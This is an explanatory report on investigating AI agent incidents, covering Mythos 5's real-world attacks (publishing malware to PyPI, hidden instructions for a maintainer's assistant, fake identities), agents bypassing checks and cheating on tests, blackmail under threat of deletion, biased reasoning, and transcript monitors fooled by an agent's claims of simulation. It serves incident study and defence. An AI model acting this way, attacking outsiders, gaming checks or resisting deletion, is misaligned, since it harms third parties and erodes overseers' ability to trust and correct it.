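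A model that suspects its behaviour is being tested may attack less. In the 100 challenges, Mythos 5 raised the possibility of a test in 2% of its runs, while the newer Claude models did so much more often. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic suggests better training may have contributed to the newer models' low attack rates, while AISI can't rule out that the models were cautious because they recognised a test. This uncertainty is a bigger problem for comparing models than for the inquiry into Mythos 5, which seldom seemed to suspect a test.

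Earlier misconduct in the context also affects the result. When AISI's replays began, the summary already listed the agent's GitHub account and a public post in which it had hidden instructions for the maintainer's AI assistant. The replays therefore tested whether the agent would stop an attack already in progress. Even the models that stopped typically didn't undo the earlier actions against the maintainer. In the 100 challenges, the starting summary described failed attempts to solve the task instead of an attack, and Mythos 5 still attempted a delivery in 60% of runs. Earlier misconduct therefore can't be the only cause. But the difference between 60% and 100% doesn't measure how much it contributed, because the scenarios were different.

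The compaction summary could have been a turning point. Its original wording called the maintainers "personas" and described one as an AI agent, recording a guess as fact. Järviniemi and colleagues replaced the misleading descriptions in all their replays, and Mythos 5 still kept attacking. This shows that the attack could continue without the descriptions, but not whether the descriptions helped to start it. An investigator could test this by replaying an earlier part of the run with the original wording and again with the neutral wording.

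Resampling a single run can also miss a cause that lies in another run. AISI found that one agent had left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used what it had left behind. If investigators resampled only a later agent's run, those messages would be present in every sample, and the first agent's decision to post them would not be among the decisions tested.

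Finally, investigators need access to the original model. Anthropic offers Mythos 5 by invitation only, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. AISI could also run it with its filters off and read its full reasoning, which few outsiders could arrange. Another model may behave differently from the same point in the same run. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every replay with all 16 clarifications, while Opus 5.5 never did. An investigator who had only Opus 5.5 might have concluded that the attack was a rare accident. If the provider has withdrawn the original model, investigators can still search the transcript for the first error and the last chance to stop, but they can't measure how much either changed the risk.

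## Can investigators tell what the agent intended?

Suppose replays showed that when the server refuses a command from the shop's agent, the agent looks for another credential nine times out of ten. The owners would know how likely the behaviour was, but not why it happened. The agent may have thought it had permission, mistaken the refusal for a technical fault, or recognised the refusal as a limit and got around it. Before investigators can choose between these explanations, they have to decide what "intent" means for a model.

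### What intent can mean

In the simplest sense, intent is the reason an agent gives for its actions, either in its chain of thought at the time or when asked later. The stated reason is easy to find in a transcript, but it may be incomplete or false.

Intent can also mean a stable tendency to bring about some outcome even when circumstances change. If somebody else frees up disk space, the shop's agent should stop looking for credentials if space was all it wanted, but keep looking if it wants administrator access for its own sake. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post about investigating models' motives, takes roughly this view, defining motivations as simple factors that help explain a model's behaviour across many contexts.

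A third possibility is to look for intent in the model's activations, the patterns of activity inside its network. These might represent a goal or belief that the model never writes down. Researchers can interpret some of them, but the tools are new and sometimes give wrong results.

The three kinds of evidence can conflict, and the agent may not have had a single motive. According to the post, one part of a network might drive an action while another represents disapproval of it.

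The post classes a harmful action as misalignment if the system knowingly acted against the user's intent, and as a mistake if it didn't realise it was causing harm. To tell the two apart, investigators have to determine what the system knew, which is usually the hardest thing to establish.

### Why one bad action does not settle it

A company might catch its model deleting the code that monitors it. The model may have been trying to escape oversight or to make the program faster. If it was only confused, a filter that asks a person to approve destructive commands would probably be enough, but a model that wanted to escape would work around the filter. The post calls investigating the model's motive "model forensics".

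They list ten cases in which alarming behaviour turned out to have a more harmless explanation. In one, models solving maths problems disabled a mechanism that would have shut them down, despite instructions not to. The behaviour looked like self-preservation, but it disappeared when researchers made clear that the shutdown instruction took priority. In another, Claude Opus 4.1 blackmailed people in 86% of runs when it faced deletion. The rate fell to 18% after researchers removed an instruction to consider what its situation meant for its goals.

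The researchers chose these cases to illustrate a point, so the cases don't show how often alarming behaviour is harmless. Some of the explanations also aren't very reassuring. One is that Claude Mythos Preview took risky actions because its drive to finish the user's task outweighed the danger.

*Model Incrimination*, the group's 2026 paper, sets out a two-step method. Investigators first read the chain of thought to find possible motives, then change the prompt or the environment to test the predictions that follow from each one. Nobody knows the true motive, so the researchers rely on agreement among several independent experiments.

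One case concerns Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model. Its task was to add an automatic check for a type of coding error and then save its changes. The code already contained many such errors, which blocked the save. In 13% of runs, Kimi violated its instructions by bypassing the check instead of fixing the errors. It often wrote that fixing them would be a lot of work.

Kimi bypassed the check less often when there were fewer errors, as we would expect if it was avoiding effort. If it had misunderstood the task and thought the errors should stay, we would expect it to sometimes give that advice when asked about the same situation in the third person, but it never did. The researchers concluded that Kimi has a real tendency to avoid effort.

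The investigators were less sure whether Kimi knew that the developer would object. To test this, they let Kimi choose how much of its work someone would review. A model trying to hide that it had bypassed the check should choose a narrow review more often after doing so, but Kimi did not. This is weak evidence that Kimi did not know the developer would object, because it may have suspected a test or may not have seen how a narrow review would help.

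An earlier study by the same group, *Why did my model do that*, shows how stated reasons can mislead. While improving an email asking investors for money, Kimi K2.5 found a document showing that the main client used the company's product to monitor an ethnic minority in Myanmar. It raised the problem in the email in 65% of runs. Ethics was not the reason Kimi gave most often, but removing the ethical content lowered the rate to 35%, about three times the effect of any other single change.

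Ethical concern did not fully explain Kimi's disclosures either. Kimi disclosed the problem in 88% of runs when the email went to the company's board and in 23% when it went to a regulator, so the recipient's financial stake seems to have mattered. Some motives had no visible effect until the researchers removed stronger ones, so an investigator who changes one thing at a time could wrongly rule out a motive that contributed.

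Researchers can also apply this approach to many situations at once. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins et al., 2026) measured how 12 features of an environment affected models' unsanctioned behaviour. Six were strategic, meaning roughly that they should matter to a model pursuing a goal of its own. UK AISI gives the example of a model that deletes important messages less often when it learns that people are watching. The strategic features had about as much influence as the other six, which included clearer instructions. AISI takes this as evidence that earlier one-off incidents partly reflected real misalignment.

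### The four Claude incidents

Anthropic's inquiry into its own models is the fullest public attempt to establish intent after real harm. It covered four incidents, all in cybersecurity exercises built by an outside company, Irregular. In the exercises, a Claude model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a piece of data. Anthropic told the model that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. Anthropic did not tell the model which systems were off limits.

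| Model | How it came to attack real systems | What it did | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 (four runs) | It found a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one | In the most aggressive run, it downloaded user records and deleted an account | It lost access |
| Mythos 5 | It planned to plant malware in software that a simulated employee would install | It published the malware, which 15 real systems installed, then entered a security company's database | The session timed out |
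| Internal research model | Its target shut down after 24 hours, and it went looking for it | It broke into an unrelated company's system | It recognised a real company and stopped |
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | It broke its own target by accident and could not end the task | It took control of an outsider's machine and read one person's data | It used up its token budget |

Mythos 5 was trying to publish its package on PyPI, the public site from which most Python software comes. It needed an email address to register, and it thought it needed a phone number to get one. To pay for the phone number, it tried to use other people's payment credentials and to find cryptocurrency. It eventually found a free email provider that PyPI had not blocked.

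Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) covers the first three incidents in the table. The company concluded that the models attacked real systems mostly because they believed the systems were part of the exercise. It called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure.

That was a reasonable first reading, because Anthropic had told the models that they were offline, exercises of this kind often include realistic details, and the models often called the internet a simulation. But there were already reasons to doubt it. Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was real and kept going, and Anthropic noted that a human participant in Mythos 5's position would probably have realised the package was going onto the real PyPI.

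In September, Anthropic withdrew the explanation because it had relied only on what the models said they believed. Anthropic instead attributed the incidents to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify its actions, and to recklessness, a willingness to risk harm to finish a task. It reached this view using several methods, each with weaknesses. It has examined the Opus 4.6 incident only briefly.

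### What Mythos 5 wrote

Anthropic's main method was to read the chain of thought alongside the actions. Mythos 5 reached the real internet at about action 30 and generally called it a simulation from then on. At action 81, it noticed that PyPI's sign-up page had bot protection and wrote that this "smells like the REAL internet". At action 82, it wrote that uploading malware to the real PyPI would be a real attack and not acceptable. It then decided that the internet was probably simulated, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026, which was the correct year.

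Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence by showing separate copies of the model each tool result on its own and asking whether it pointed to a real or a simulated system. The copies judged that 79% of the results pointed to a real system. In the run itself, Mythos 5 clearly made that judgment for only three results, or about 1%. It treated 72% as part of the simulation and did not address the question for the other 27%. These figures imply a total of roughly 300 results, so the comparison probably covers only part of the run's 1,881 actions.

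The gap between 79% and 1% overstates the bias. The copies were answering a direct question, while the original model was busy with a task and raised the question only occasionally. Anthropic had also assured the original model that it was offline, but the copies saw the results without that context. An agent with good reason to expect a simulation should give less weight to realistic details.

Still, the assurance can't outweigh any amount of evidence. Suppose an agent starts out 99% sure that it is in a simulation, and then sees results that are each 1.5 times as likely on the real internet. After n independent results, the odds that the internet is real are

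(1/99) × 1.5ⁿ

After twelve results, the odds are about 1.3 to 1 in favour of the real internet over a simulation. Mythos 5 saw many more than twelve, but they were not independent, because one very good simulation could explain them all. It therefore needed a test that even a good simulation would probably fail. Anthropic found that it never systematically tested whether it was on the real internet.

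### What it answered

Anthropic also cut the transcript at many points, inserted a question from a person and sampled the model's answers. Shortly after Mythos 5 settled on its plan, at about action 70, it acknowledged possible effects on real systems in up to 88% of answers. The share had fallen to about 15% by action 250. It was near zero after the first compaction and remained so while the model published its package.

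The evidence had not weakened in the meantime. AISI saw a similar change when it questioned Mythos 5 during the model's attack on a GitHub project. The rate of acknowledgement jumped to about 40% after the second compaction, so the answers may depend heavily on how a summary happens to describe the situation.

In another test, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers to an ordinary question and in 27% when the question described the answer as a private note that the operators would not read. The model may have been holding back its doubts from the operators, or the word "private" may itself make confessions more likely. Asking both versions of the question in an exercise that really is a simulation would help to separate these explanations, because any increase there would have to come from the wording.

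When the model conceded some chance of harm, Anthropic asked why it was continuing. In 56% of cases it took back the concession and insisted that everything was simulated, and in 7% it stopped or limited its actions. In one exchange, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When challenged, it called that figure a lazy hedge and lowered it to 2% or less without new evidence.

A general problem with this method is that the answer can depend on how the question is worded. Anthropic found that "What's going on?" often produced a different answer from "Are you connected to the real internet?" Some models also deny things about themselves. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with hidden behaviours, such as a secret political loyalty, and trained them not to confess when asked directly. A denial is therefore weak evidence, at least when nobody knows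 how training has shaped the model's answers about itself.

### What it did when the evidence changed

Edited replays don't depend on the model's account of itself. Anthropic reran Mythos 5 from action 58, when it was still exploring, and from action 67, when it was about to commit to the malware plan. At each point, the researchers added either signs that the internet was real, such as genuine-looking certificate details, or signs that it was fake.

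When researchers added signs at action 67 that the target was real, the share of replays in which the model wrote that it might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. But the model took actions outside the exercise in about 45% of replays, whatever the researchers added. At action 58, it did so in 74% to 89% of replays. In one replay, it wrote that the site looked real, or like a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless".

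After Anthropic added a line stating outright that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica, the model no longer uploaded the package by its original route in any replay, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to upload it.

In another test, Anthropic reminded the model that only the systems named in its task were in scope, and varied how many turns the model took between the reminder and the decision.

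| Model turns after the reminder | Replays in which Mythos 5 stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

The reminder was still in the context window after three turns, but the model's own recent activity seems to have outweighed it, similar to the momentum in Anthropic's replays of the AISI run. Anthropic found the same pattern in the Opus 4.7 and research model incidents. Neither a fixed intention to attack nor simple ignorance of the limits explains this behavior well. A model intent on attacking would have ignored the reminder from the start, and a model that had just learned the limits should have kept to them.

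These replays share the weaknesses of other resampling, and the added text may look artificial.

### What its activations suggested

Anthropic used two tools to look for beliefs that Mythos 5 had not written down. A natural language autoencoder turns activations into a paragraph of ordinary language, and the template lens measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a given word.

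The template lens found words of doubt, such as "perhaps", at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in comparable text. The autoencoder described the environment as real at 44 of the 234 actions where the model's text explicitly called it simulated.

These are weak signs of unspoken doubt. Autoencoder output can include made-up details, and the 44 cases are hard to interpret without knowing how often the tool gives the same result when the environment really is simulated. The tool also described some of the model's answers as "building a justification for continuing", but the model was writing an argument for continuing at the time, so that phrase may only describe the text. Anthropic doesn't treat either result as decisive.

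### A model that stopped, and one that asked the wrong question

The research model stopped by itself when it recognised a real company, so in July it looked much better than Mythos 5. Anthropic cited this as grounds for cautious optimism. But when Anthropic later replayed the run from that point, for up to ten actions at a time, the model stopped in only 5.5% of replays.

The model might still have stopped eventually. If each stretch of ten actions had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, about half of all runs would stop within 120 actions, since 0.945¹² is about 0.5. But many runs might never stop if the model's choices depend on a view it has already formed. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

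The model's conduct depended on what it believed was real. It never stopped when Anthropic replaced the company's name with a fictional one, and it always stopped when the researchers began its reasoning with a statement that the company was real. After its target disappeared, the model had also spent about 50,000 tokens testing whether the internet was genuine, and concluded that it was in a sealed replica. It reached the same conclusion in 75% of replays of this period.

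The tests were genuine, but the model's reading of them was biased. It judged 31% of its observations to be signs of a real system, while a separate copy judged 66% of them that way. When Anthropic pointed this out, the model at least partly admitted the bias each time it answered.

The slant probably came from a drive to finish the task. When Anthropic gave the model clear evidence that it was on the real internet, it did not attack, but it always began looking for another target that might be simulated. When it could give up without penalty, it always did so within four turns of finding its target gone. The early version of Opus 4.6 didn't have that option because its command for ending the task didn't work. It tried to give up seven more times during the run, which a model looking for an excuse to attack outsiders would be unlikely to do.

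Opus 4.7 correctly identified its target as a real company in 89% of answers, and in 75% it said that it had authorisation to be there. The site was reachable from the exercise and had the right name, so the model seems to have assumed that the company had agreed to take part, and replays support this interpretation.

| What Anthropic added | Rate of action against the real company |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% |
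| A record showing that the business was years old | 67% |
| A banner on the site saying that access was not permitted | 23%, nearly all of it only reading |
| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

Evidence about permission made a large difference, while more evidence that the situation was real made none. The model raised the question of permission unprompted in only 1.5% of replays. When Anthropic asked who exactly had authorised access to a real company's system, the model always conceded that nobody had. That was a leading question, so the replays are better evidence than the model's answer.

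The same design would work for the shop. Investigators could reword the server's refusal message to include the rule that agents may not delete databases. If the agent then stopped, it had probably mistaken the original refusal for a technical fault. If it still looked for a token, it was willing to bypass a limit it had read.

### How faithful is reasoning text?

A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects the process that produced the action. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), it may be unfaithful because the model justifies a choice it has already made, because the text helps the model compute without describing the computation, or because the text contains hidden information. Anthropic and OpenAI publish some tests of faithfulness but measure it differently, and no leading developer reports a comprehensive set.

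Researchers disagree about how to measure whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer. Some change the reasoning and see whether the answer changes, while others compare the reasoning with the model's activations. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that training a model to do better on one measure may not improve the others. An investigator therefore can't look up a general reliability figure for a model's reasoning.

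A model's account of what it would do can be even less informative. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) compared models' choices in written dilemmas with their behaviour in coding tasks where one test contradicted the instructions. Gemini 3.6 Flash chose a shortcut in only two of 200 dilemmas but cheated in all 120 coding episodes. Kimi K3 never chose a shortcut in the dilemmas but cheated in 83 coding episodes. Across seven models at different levels of pressure, stated willingness to cheat had almost no correlation with actual cheating (a rank correlation of 0.08, where 1 would be perfect agreement).

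In 70 of the 83 episodes in which Kimi K3 cheated, it clearly described the contradiction and requested a corrected test. Gemini also broke the rule but never mentioned the contradiction. Investigators should therefore examine a model's willingness to break a rule separately from its willingness to hide the breach.

Self-reports are sometimes useful. In *Misaligned models rate themselves as more harmful*, researchers trained GPT-4.1 models to behave badly and then trained them to behave well again. The models' ratings of their own harmfulness rose and fell with their behaviour, with correlations of 0.79 to 0.90. The models may have been observing themselves, or the training may have taught them to play a character who describes itself as harmful. Either way, an investigator of a real incident usually has one model with an unknown history, and can't compare its answers with those of better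 and worse versions.

Anthropic says it trusts reasoning text and follow-up answers most, because researchers have the most experience with them. Its own inquiry suggests a different ranking, since the July explanation came from reading the reasoning text, and edited replays did much to overturn it. Anthropic is also more confident in comparisons between conditions than in single percentages, because the AI graders that produced them may be too strict or too lenient.

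Reasoning text is still very hard to replace as a source of hypotheses. Without it, Anthropic might not have thought to test whether signs of a simulation mattered. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* argues that even a chain of thought that let a monitor answer every yes-or-no question correctly would not be enough, because investigators need the text to discover which questions to ask.

### Honest error, biased reasoning or indifference?

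Mythos 5's intent is the hardest to determine. If it made an honest mistake, Anthropic's false assurance explains much of it, and its training may also have contributed. Many of its training environments were simulations, so Anthropic suspects that its models tend to assume they are in one when they are unsure. But an honestly mistaken agent should have changed its conduct as well as its words as the signs that the environment was real grew stronger. Other models were also less likely to proceed from the same point. In a test of the next turn only, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 always declined to proceed, while Mythos 5 declined in about 23% of samples.

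Indifference to real harm would explain why those signs had so little effect. Mythos 5 also wrote five times that its next step would work whether or not the internet was real, though never while considering a harmful action. The main evidence against indifference is that a plain statement that the host was real stopped the upload. But a model that cared only about winning might also have stopped, if it concluded that a package on the real internet would never reach its simulated target. Investigators could settle this by running a replay in which the model is told both that PyPI is real and that the target would install from it.

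The incident that AISI investigated makes indifference more plausible, because Mythos 5 kept attacking after AISI's edited summary stated that the maintainer was a real person. It had also created fake identities, which *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) describes as severe dishonesty. In the PyPI incident, Anthropic found no attempt to conceal anything. But AISI's replays started when the attack was well under way, while the PyPI replays started before the upload, so some of the difference could come from a tendency to continue what was already begun.

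Biased reasoning fits the PyPI evidence best. Mythos 5 could recognise signs that the environment was real when it saw them separately, but it acknowledged the risk less often once it had committed itself, and it withdrew its concessions under pressure. Anthropic's later simulations also suggest biased reasoning. Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in 82% of 150 runs. In 76% of the harmful runs, it treated the whole environment as simulated. In the other 24%, it accepted that the systems were real but decided that the people were bots or actors. It never said in a harmful run that both were real. The environments were simulated, so these conclusions were correct, but when Mythos 5 accepted that the systems were real and decided that the people were fake instead, it seems to have been looking for any conclusion that would still permit the action.

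Training also provides some evidence that pressure to complete tasks contributes to biased reasoning, although Anthropic has not found a single root cause. Before it finished Mythos 5, Anthropic removed certain exercises, including tasks that are impossible by design and reward the model only for accepting failure. When it trained another version with a broader set of such exercises, the average score for biased reasoning was about 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

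Biased reasoning is hard to classify as either misalignment or a mistake. Anthropic found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of misleading anyone, so it is hard to say that it knew it was doing wrong. But at action 82 it had written that uploading malware to the real PyPI would not be acceptable, so it knew the rule. Anthropic classifies the behaviour as misalignment and has changed both its training and its test environments. Closing the internet connection would have prevented these attacks, but it would not have changed the model's tendency to explain away inconvenient evidence.

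## Can AI systems read the transcripts that people cannot?

Most evidence of an agent's intent comes from its transcript, but after a large incident nobody has time to read every transcript. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 from the Hugging Face intrusion, many of them millions of tokens long. If they averaged two million tokens, or about 1.5 million words, one person reading full time at 250 words a minute would need about 65 years. OpenAI eventually let the investigators' AI systems process 400 million tokens a minute, enough to get through a set of that size in under seven minutes.

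The investigators went over the material many times and estimate that they used about $400,000 of API credits, or roughly $300 per transcript. OpenAI provided the credits free. The evidence so far suggests that AI systems are good at finding what an investigator asks for, but worse at judging conduct or noticing what they have missed.

### From a long transcript to an answer

Suppose the shop's run had 2,000 steps, with the six that matter scattered among them. An AI-assisted reading could work like this.

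1. An ordinary program filters the transcript for steps that contain errors, credentials, deletions or new network addresses. It is fast, but it can't find anything its rules don't cover.
2. A language model splits the run into episodes, such as "looks for large files" or "tries to delete the database". Compactions and the start of a subagent are natural boundaries.
3. Software clusters similar episodes. If the agent cleared forty temporary folders in the same way, a person needs to read only one or two of those episodes.
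4. The model summarises in layers. It summarises each of 100 episodes, then each batch of ten summaries, then the ten results.
5. An investigator asks a question, such as how the agent got the token. The model searches for relevant steps and answers from their original text.
6. The model gives a step number for each claim, as in "found an administrator's token in an old script (step 1,412)".

Summaries lose details. If each layer keeps a given detail nine times out of ten, three layers keep it only 73% of the time. The owner's warning about customers was one sentence, and an investigator who relied on the top summary could lose it as the agent did, so the fifth step is to return to the original text. Using the step numbers, a program can check that a quotation appears there, and a person can check that it supports the claim.

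### Tools for parts of the job

*Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source package, developed largely at AISI, that splits and labels long runs. The package builds on an earlier AISI tool, and UK AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* sets out a step-by-step procedure for that tool. Transect numbers each of the agent's outputs. Some of its scanners copy recorded facts, such as compactions and token counts, without using a model. Others use a language model to label the agent's behaviour with categories the user defined beforehand. The package puts the facts and labels on one timeline, so a reviewer can see whether a change in behaviour came soon after a compaction and open the original text at that point.

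Pilditch and colleagues tried it on an agent that had spent almost 13 million tokens on a machine learning research project, 89% of them in subagents. Claude Opus 4.7, the same model the agent ran on, labelled each of the main agent's 580 outputs five times, and all five labels agreed for 81.7% of them. The researchers warn that a model with a consistent blind spot can give the same wrong label five times, so they would need labels from human experts to measure accuracy.

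Giving each output only one label can also hide other things the agent was doing. Only two of the 580 outputs were labelled "hypothesising". The agent may have formed few hypotheses, or it may have formed them while doing something else. In the shop's run, the search for another credential could likewise be labelled only as "troubleshooting". Transect also labels subagents by the instructions they received, so it would describe the shop's subagent as checking whether anything used the database, without showing that its search was too narrow.

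An extra scanner recorded 922 cases in which one session read a file that another had written. In 558 of these cases, the purpose remained unclear.

To recover such connections within a run, Wu, Castelo and colleagues (2026), in *AgentTrails*, turn a chronological log into a provenance graph. Their software links an earlier result e_j to a later tool call c_i when the call's inputs repeat an identifying string from the result, such as a filename or web address:

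K(e_j) ∩ refs(c_i) ≠ ∅, with j < i

Here K(e_j) is the set of identifying strings in the result, and refs(c_i) is the set of references in the call. The software stores looser matches, such as shared search terms, as candidates. A language model can then propose changes to the graph, and the software rejects any that put an effect before its cause. Like HunterAgent, the software keeps exact links, candidates and the model's changes separate. In the shop's case, the old script's filename would link the search that found the script to the call that read it.

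AgentTrails can also merge several runs into one graph by grouping similar tool calls. Investigators could use this to compare replays and see where the original run departed from the others. Wu and colleagues have hand-labeled 234 correct links in ten transcripts to test the system, but they have not finished the full evaluation or tested AgentTrails on very long transcripts.

Docent, from the non-profit research group Transluce, helps people explore transcripts interactively and find unexpected behaviour or corrupted tasks. This is useful early in an inquiry, when investigators may not yet know what to ask. A fixed configuration like Transect's is better when someone else has to repeat the analysis. Such tools are also now part of ordinary testing. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has used AI analysis to find models cheating on its tests, according to its paper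 *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*.

### A search of 481 million transcripts

Sometimes investigators first have to find out which runs caused harm. Anthropic began looking on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and by the next day it had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs. This first scan used AI agents to find relevant material, and it missed a batch of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic discovered the batch in August while collecting transcripts for METR, and found a fourth incident in it. Reading the original selection more carefully would not have revealed this incident, because the selection did not include those transcripts.

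Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, including training runs, subagent logs and many tests unrelated to cybersecurity. The first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) with signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and Claude reviewed them. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

Suppose Claude raised a false alarm on 0.1% of the 9.2 million. People would have 9,200 harmless cases to check, which would take about 1,500 hours at ten minutes each. The four incidents involved seven runs, so only about one flagged case in 1,300 would be real.

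Checking what the first stage missed is harder. Suppose people read n randomly chosen transcripts that it had not flagged and found no incidents. The 95% upper limit on p, the share of unflagged transcripts that contain one, comes from

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

For a clean sample of 10,000, the limit is 0.03%. But 0.03% of the roughly 472 million unflagged transcripts is about 140,000. A clean sample would show that the filter was not badly broken, but it could not rule out a few missed incidents, or even thousands.

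Known incidents provide a more direct test. The search found all four, but a search that detects only 47% of incidents would still find all four about 5% of the time. The people who designed the search also knew about these four. A stronger test would be to plant invented incidents among the transcripts without telling the people or models searching them. If they found all of 59 varied examples, Anthropic could estimate that the search detects at least 95% of incidents of those kinds.

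On a fixed budget, reviewing more transcripts also means reading each one less thoroughly. At the roughly $300 per transcript that METR's inquiry used, reviewing 9.2 million transcripts would cost about $2.8 billion. Claude's review must have been much cheaper per transcript, probably because many transcripts were shorter and the reading was less thorough. A quick review should catch an obvious attack but is more likely to miss one that the agent explains away.

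### When the model refuses

Hugging Face first tried to analyse its logs with leading commercial models. The logs were full of real attack commands, and the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish the victim from an attacker. Staff switched to GLM-5.2, a publicly downloadable model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on their own servers. They used it to rebuild the timeline, list the credentials the attacker had touched and separate real damage from decoy activity. Running the model on their own servers also kept the attacker's data, and the credentials it contained, inside the company.

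Wijk and colleagues encountered the same kind of filter at OpenAI, which gave them access to GPT-5.6 Sol without it. Most victims of an attack cannot count on such help from a model's developer.

Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote a post-mortem of the intrusion, recommends in a post for the security training company SANS that organisations test a downloadable model before they need one. Lee does not consider an arrangement to request exceptions from a provider an adequate substitute. The test should include misleading material. Lee reports that the Hugging Face evidence was full of agents' monologues and of benchmark code that responders could not tell from real rootkits, a type of malware that hides deep in a system. As a result, Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies. An AI analyst faces the same difficulty, since an agent may describe an attack at length, or write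 the code for it, without running it.

### How accurate are they?

*Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Security Incident Analysis* (Cadet, Koh and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 17 malware incidents and one multi-stage attack on a company network. The system first runs fixed queries that compress thousands of log entries into short patterns. It then retrieves the patterns most relevant to each question and gives them to the model. The table shows recall, the share of correct findings that each model reported, for four of the models.

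| Model | Average recall on the malware incidents |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 94% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, run locally | 81% |
| Cisco Foundation-Sec-8B, specialised in security | 71% |

For the multi-stage attack, the best results were 100% precision, meaning every step the model reported was correct, and 96% recall when the prompt asked it to list each step. Without filtering and retrieval, the logs did not fit in the context window, and the model missed all of the attackers' infrastructure.

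Cadet and colleagues found that errors occurred when no query covered the evidence, when retrieval left it out, or when the model reasoned badly about the evidence it had. A better model fixes only the last problem. The researchers also developed their queries using known examples of the attacks they tested, so results on an unfamiliar kind of incident would probably be worse.

*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 229 questions about 25 incidents, and on 135 alerts that might or might not be real. Newer models such as Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 did much better than older ones but still had plenty of room for improvement. Today's best models are considerably stronger than any in either paper, so these figures probably understate what an investigator could now achieve. But both sets of questions are mostly about facts, such as which machine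 was infected, so the results are weak evidence of how well a model can judge whether an agent knew it was breaking a rule.

The researchers also rewrote many of the questions, which came from training exercises and often gave part of the answer away. For example, instead of asking which address was responsible for a port scan, they asked whether there was any evidence of a scan and, if so, where it came from. Investigators should word their own questions the same way, asking whether the agent realised an action was forbidden and, if so, when.

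### How AI analysts go wrong

Wijk and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to search every context window in their transcripts for twelve kinds of behaviour, one at a time. For each relevant entry, Sol explained what was happening and rated its importance from 1 to 5. Analysis agents then read the highest-rated entries and a random selection of the others, and wrote reports. The inquiry produced well over a thousand pages of this analysis, and the investigators did not have time to read much of what some searches returned.

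Some errors were omissions. An analysis agent left a large amount of data out of an early figure, and the investigators did not notice for some time. An early search for deception missed the false tool results that a later, dedicated search found. In another case, an analysis agent invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

The estimates also depended on how the investigators defined the behaviour. Sol's figure was that at least 20% of agents were interested in tampering with their transcripts, but it seems to have applied the definition narrowly. Earlier estimates were around 50%, using looser criteria that included other ways of tampering with the scoring. Both figures could be accurate, since they counted different things. ICML's *From Scores to Process Evidence* describes a method that reduces this problem by having experts settle the criteria before the automated reading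 begins.

The most worrying errors were in judgement. One agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious code change, with a misleading description, to a private Hugging Face project. The analysis agent's account did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. Wijk and colleagues found that Sol often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. This weakens their finding that agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, because that finding rests largely on Sol's searches.

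Sol was also one of the models under investigation. The investigators saw no specific sign that it lied in its analysis, but they are not confident they would have noticed. They also worry that reading about agents helping one another could have made Sol more likely to side with those agents. Even so, they think they could not have done this kind of inquiry in the time available without AI.

An AI analyst that played no part in an incident can still be misled by the agent's reasoning. Anthropic tested an after-the-fact transcript monitor, based on Claude Opus 4.8, on the run in which Mythos 5 published malware. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because Mythos 5's claims that everything was simulated led it to conclude that nobody was being harmed.

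### Which checks help?

When Anthropic removed Mythos 5's reasoning and gave the monitor only the messages, tool calls and results, the share of flagged actions rose from about 1% to about 50%. By contrast, the monitor caught the internal research model that broke into an unrelated company's system because the model had written about the harm it was causing, and it flagged nothing when it was given only the actions. Investigators should therefore run the monitor both with and without the reasoning, and have a person examine any large difference. Removing the reasoning will probably also produce more false alarms, especially in security tests, where many authorised actions look like attacks.

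Using models from different families could reduce shared blind spots. Suppose two readers each miss 20% of incidents. If their errors are independent, both will miss only 4%, but if they have the same blind spots, both will still miss 20%. Two copies of one model are probably close to the second case. Models from different companies should do better, though their errors are unlikely to be fully independent because they learn from much of the same text. Transect supports panels of different models, but its published example used only one. Using another company's model would also have avoided relying on Sol to investigate itself. Confidentiality is an obstacle, but investigators could largely solve it by running a downloadable model on their own machines.

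A second reading helps most if it is blind, meaning that the second analyst sees the original steps but not the first analyst's conclusions. In the METR inquiry, the investigators had another analysis agent review both the malicious code change and the first agent's account of it. The second agent suggested that the account may have overstated the problem, because other agents on the message board had approved the change. A second opinion can therefore make an error worse. An analyst that saw only the code and its description might have done better, because it could have judged whether they matched without reading the submitting agent's reasons for the change.

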